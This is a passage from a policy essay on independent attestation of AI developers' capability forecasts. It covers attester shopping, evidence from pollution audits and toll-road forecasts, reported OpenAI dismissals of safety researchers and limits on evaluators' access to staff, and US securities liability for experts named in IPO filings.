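Withdrawing licences works only if the regulator can recognise a bad attester in time. Forecast results alone don't allow this, because the regulator would need around 70 resolved forecasts to notice even a fairly large error. A lenient attester could collect fees for years before then. The regulator would do better to inspect files and withdraw the licence of any attester who ignored evidence, whether or not the forecast had come due. Even so, it might hesitate to withdraw a licence if only three or four attesters existed. Scholl describes governments' similar reluctance to destroy large accounting firms.

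Assigning attesters at random would stop AI developers from shopping between them. After the financial crisis, Congress had the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) study such a system for some credit ratings, but the SEC never introduced one. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve. This objection seems weaker than the rest of his argument, because a regulator could give more assignments to attesters whose findings held up best when someone else repeated the work. Attesters would then compete on quality instead of leniency.

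Pollution auditing provides good experimental evidence for assigning auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

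The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of assignment. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a forecast, because a second person can measure the same chimney but not a model that doesn't exist yet. A second attester could still recheck the forecast's starting value, the calculation and the support for the doubling time.

Pooled funding is the remedy with the most support. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, instead of developers paying them directly. Pooled funding alone would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, and evaluators would still depend on being chosen for work. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluator, and the evaluator would need a right of access that the developer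 could not withdraw after an unfavourable opinion.

In September's letter on standards, more than 200 researchers and evaluators proposed giving several outside groups at once the same access as the company's own safety staff, and full control over what they publish. Users of a forecast could then see where attesters disagreed. This would also multiply the demand for attesters, who are already scarce.

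### Talking to a developer's staff

Even if the developer neither chose nor paid the attester, the attester would still need the developer's employees to speak frankly. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the company dismissed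 her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her job and could not get the IT department to remove it.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three fired employees violated policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment. The public statements do not show which account is right, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for not giving more detail about former employees.

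Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept METR, which was among the assessors it announced in November. But the terms limit conversations with staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to an NPR story published by MPR News. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system.

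Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An attester should want the same right, so that users at least know something is missing.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious. An engineer who thinks the official doubling time is out of date might decide not to tell an outsider. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations (request reproduced in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). An attester could ask to see such rules before agreeing to do the work.

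### Toll roads

Toll road investors have relied on paid experts' forecasts for decades, so there is a record of how accurate those forecasts were. *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic Forecasts* (Bain, 2009) compared forecast and actual traffic for 104 privately financed roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. On average, actual traffic was 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so a few roads beat their forecasts while others had less than half the expected traffic.

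Traffic is hard to forecast even when nobody has a commercial interest in the forecast. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) studied 183 road projects and found that half the forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. But actual traffic was 9.5% above the forecast on average, so the optimism in Bain's sample seems to come from something about privately financed toll roads.

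The obvious explanation is that the companies hoping to build the roads paid for the forecasts, but selection could also produce much of the same pattern. Suppose five companies bid for a road, each with an honest forecast whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%. The company with the highest forecast can offer the government the most money, so it wins. The winning forecast will be about 23% too high on average, which means actual traffic of about 81% of the forecast, close to Bain's 77%. This is a form of attester shopping in which the auction, rather than a company, selects the most favorable forecast.

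An earlier study of 32 toll projects, by Bain and Michael Wilkins of the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's, found that forecasts commissioned by banks were less optimistic than others. A bank loses money if a road earns too little to repay its loan, so it has reason to want a cautious forecast. The finding suggests that it matters who hires the expert, though banks may also have been involved in safer projects.

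In Australia, some of the forecasters were sued. AECOM Australia forecast the traffic for Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel in 2005 and 2006, and the company building the tunnel used the forecast to raise money from the public. The tunnel opened in March 2010 with far less traffic than expected, and the tunnel company collapsed within a year. AECOM settled with that company's receivers in 2015 for about A$280 million, and a separate case brought by investors settled in 2016 for A$121 million. Investors in Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel also sued its forecasters and settled.

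Under Australian law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the person making it had no reasonable grounds. An attester would be asked to make a similar judgment. These cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the forecasts had reasonable grounds. The settlements were paid about ten years after the forecasts, which supports Scholl's point about slow penalties. These consultants had also made the forecasts themselves, while an attester would examine someone else's.

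### Profit forecasts in share offerings

When a company sells shares for the first time, its managers sometimes publish a profit forecast, and in some countries accountants report on it. This is much closer to attestation. Canadian accountants once reviewed such forecasts, which gives limited assurance, and later switched to auditing them in full. *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts* (McConomy, 1998) found that the reviewed forecasts were too high on average and that the audited ones had less of this bias.

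This suggests that more thorough work by the attester can reduce the bias in a forecast. But the study compared different periods, and the economy and the kinds of companies selling shares may have changed between them. Publishing a forecast was also optional for Canadian companies, so some with weak forecasts may have stopped once an audit was required. The average bias can also be small even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

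In Hong Kong, accountants must report on the profit forecasts in these offerings, and Cheng and Firth (2000) found that actual profits tended to exceed the forecasts. Companies there usually forecast the current year, so they already know several months of results. An attester of AI forecasts would have that advantage for the starting value but not for the doubling time.

### Liability when a company sells shares

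In the United States, an attester would face some of the greatest legal risk if a developer used the opinion to sell shares to the public. The developer must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that document contains a materially untrue statement or a misleading omission. They can sue the developer, its directors, the banks that underwrite the offering, and any expert who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of the document. They don't have to prove that the expert intended to deceive.

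An expert is liable only for their own part of a registration statement. They have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that their part was true when the statement took effect. An attester of the hypothetical forecast would use its work records to support this defence, and would have to keep checking for new models until the effective date.

The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion does not create liability just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can be misleading if it omits important facts about how the speaker reached it. An attester who wrote "we found nothing to suggest the trend will change" without looking at the developer's chip orders could therefore be liable, even if the opinion was sincere. Investors must bring Section 11 claims within three years of the offering, so someone who bought shares in 2026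 could not use Section 11 in 2031 to sue over a forecast for 2030.

In Item 10(b) of Regulation S-K, the SEC encourages companies to publish projections of their economic performance that have a reasonable basis, and accepts that an outside review can help to support that basis. A company that includes the review in a filing should disclose the reviewer's qualifications, the extent of the review, the reviewer's relationship with the company, and how it sought or obtained the review. If the filing is a registration statement, the reviewer counts as an expert and must consent in writing.

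The disclosure about how the company obtained the review would be particularly useful against shopping for a lenient attester, because a developer that had tried four stricter ones first would probably have to mention them. Item 10(b) is about figures such as revenue and profit, so it might not cover a forecast of a time horizon unless the developer used it to support its financial projections.

Liability can also drive experts away. Until 2010, an SEC rule exempted credit rating agencies from expert liability under Section 11. Congress removed the exemption after the financial crisis, and the agencies refused to let companies include their ratings in registration statements. Sales of some asset-backed securities depended on those ratings, so the SEC allowed the offerings to go ahead without them. AI attesters have far less money than Moody's and might well refuse to take on this liability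 too.

### The safe harbour and its gap

In 1995 Congress created a *safe harbour* that protects companies from private lawsuits over certain forward-looking statements. A statement qualifies if the company identifies it as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings with it, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law explicitly covers outside reviewers the company hires and their reports assessing its forward-looking statements. An attestation of a forecast could fit this description almost exactly.

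But the protection does not apply to initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, covers IPOs but offers weaker protection. It protects a forward-looking statement, including one by an outside reviewer, unless the investor shows that it lacked a reasonable basis or was not made in good faith. Neither protection covers statements of present fact, such as the claim that a developer's best model now has a time horizon of 20 hours.

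### AI developers going public

Two major AI developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, went public in 2026. SpaceX listed in June. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

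Forecasts of AI capabilities matter to Anthropic's investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic predicted that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. If that is right, an investor has as much interest in the steady-trend assumption as an insurer does but, unlike the insurer, hopes progress will outpace the trend. An attester would then have to watch for developers that assume overly fast progress.

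Damages could exhaust a small attester's funds. Suppose an attester had $71 million, the amount METR raised in commitments, and agreed to be named in an offering the size of Anthropic's. Investors can recover up to the fall in the value of their shares, minus any part that the defendants prove had other causes. If a false statement in the attester's section took just over seven cents off each share, or less than 0.1% of the price, the damages could use up all $71 million. Other defendants might pay part of the damages, but the attester could hardly count on that.

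An outside expert would be safer signing after the IPO. Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbour can cover forecasts it makes in its later reports, and an outsider's report on them. By then, however, investors have already bought their shares. The protection may also be too generous, since several appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect even a speaker who knew the statement was false.

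In May the SEC proposed exempting more companies from having an auditor attest to their internal financial controls. According to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026), the exemption would cover any company with less than 60 months of reporting history, whatever its size. Anthropic, though worth more than $1 trillion, would qualify for about its first five years of reporting. The SEC has also asked for comments on reforming Regulation S-K and the IPO process, which could affect the rules on projections.

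An attestation addressed privately to an insurer avoids most of this liability. Section 11 does not apply, and in many US states a professional who makes a careless mistake is liable only to the client and a limited group of people the professional knows will rely on the work. The specimen attestation is addressed to the developer's board and one insurer "for their use only", which would help keep that group small. If the developer wanted to quote it in a prospectus, the attester should refuse consent.
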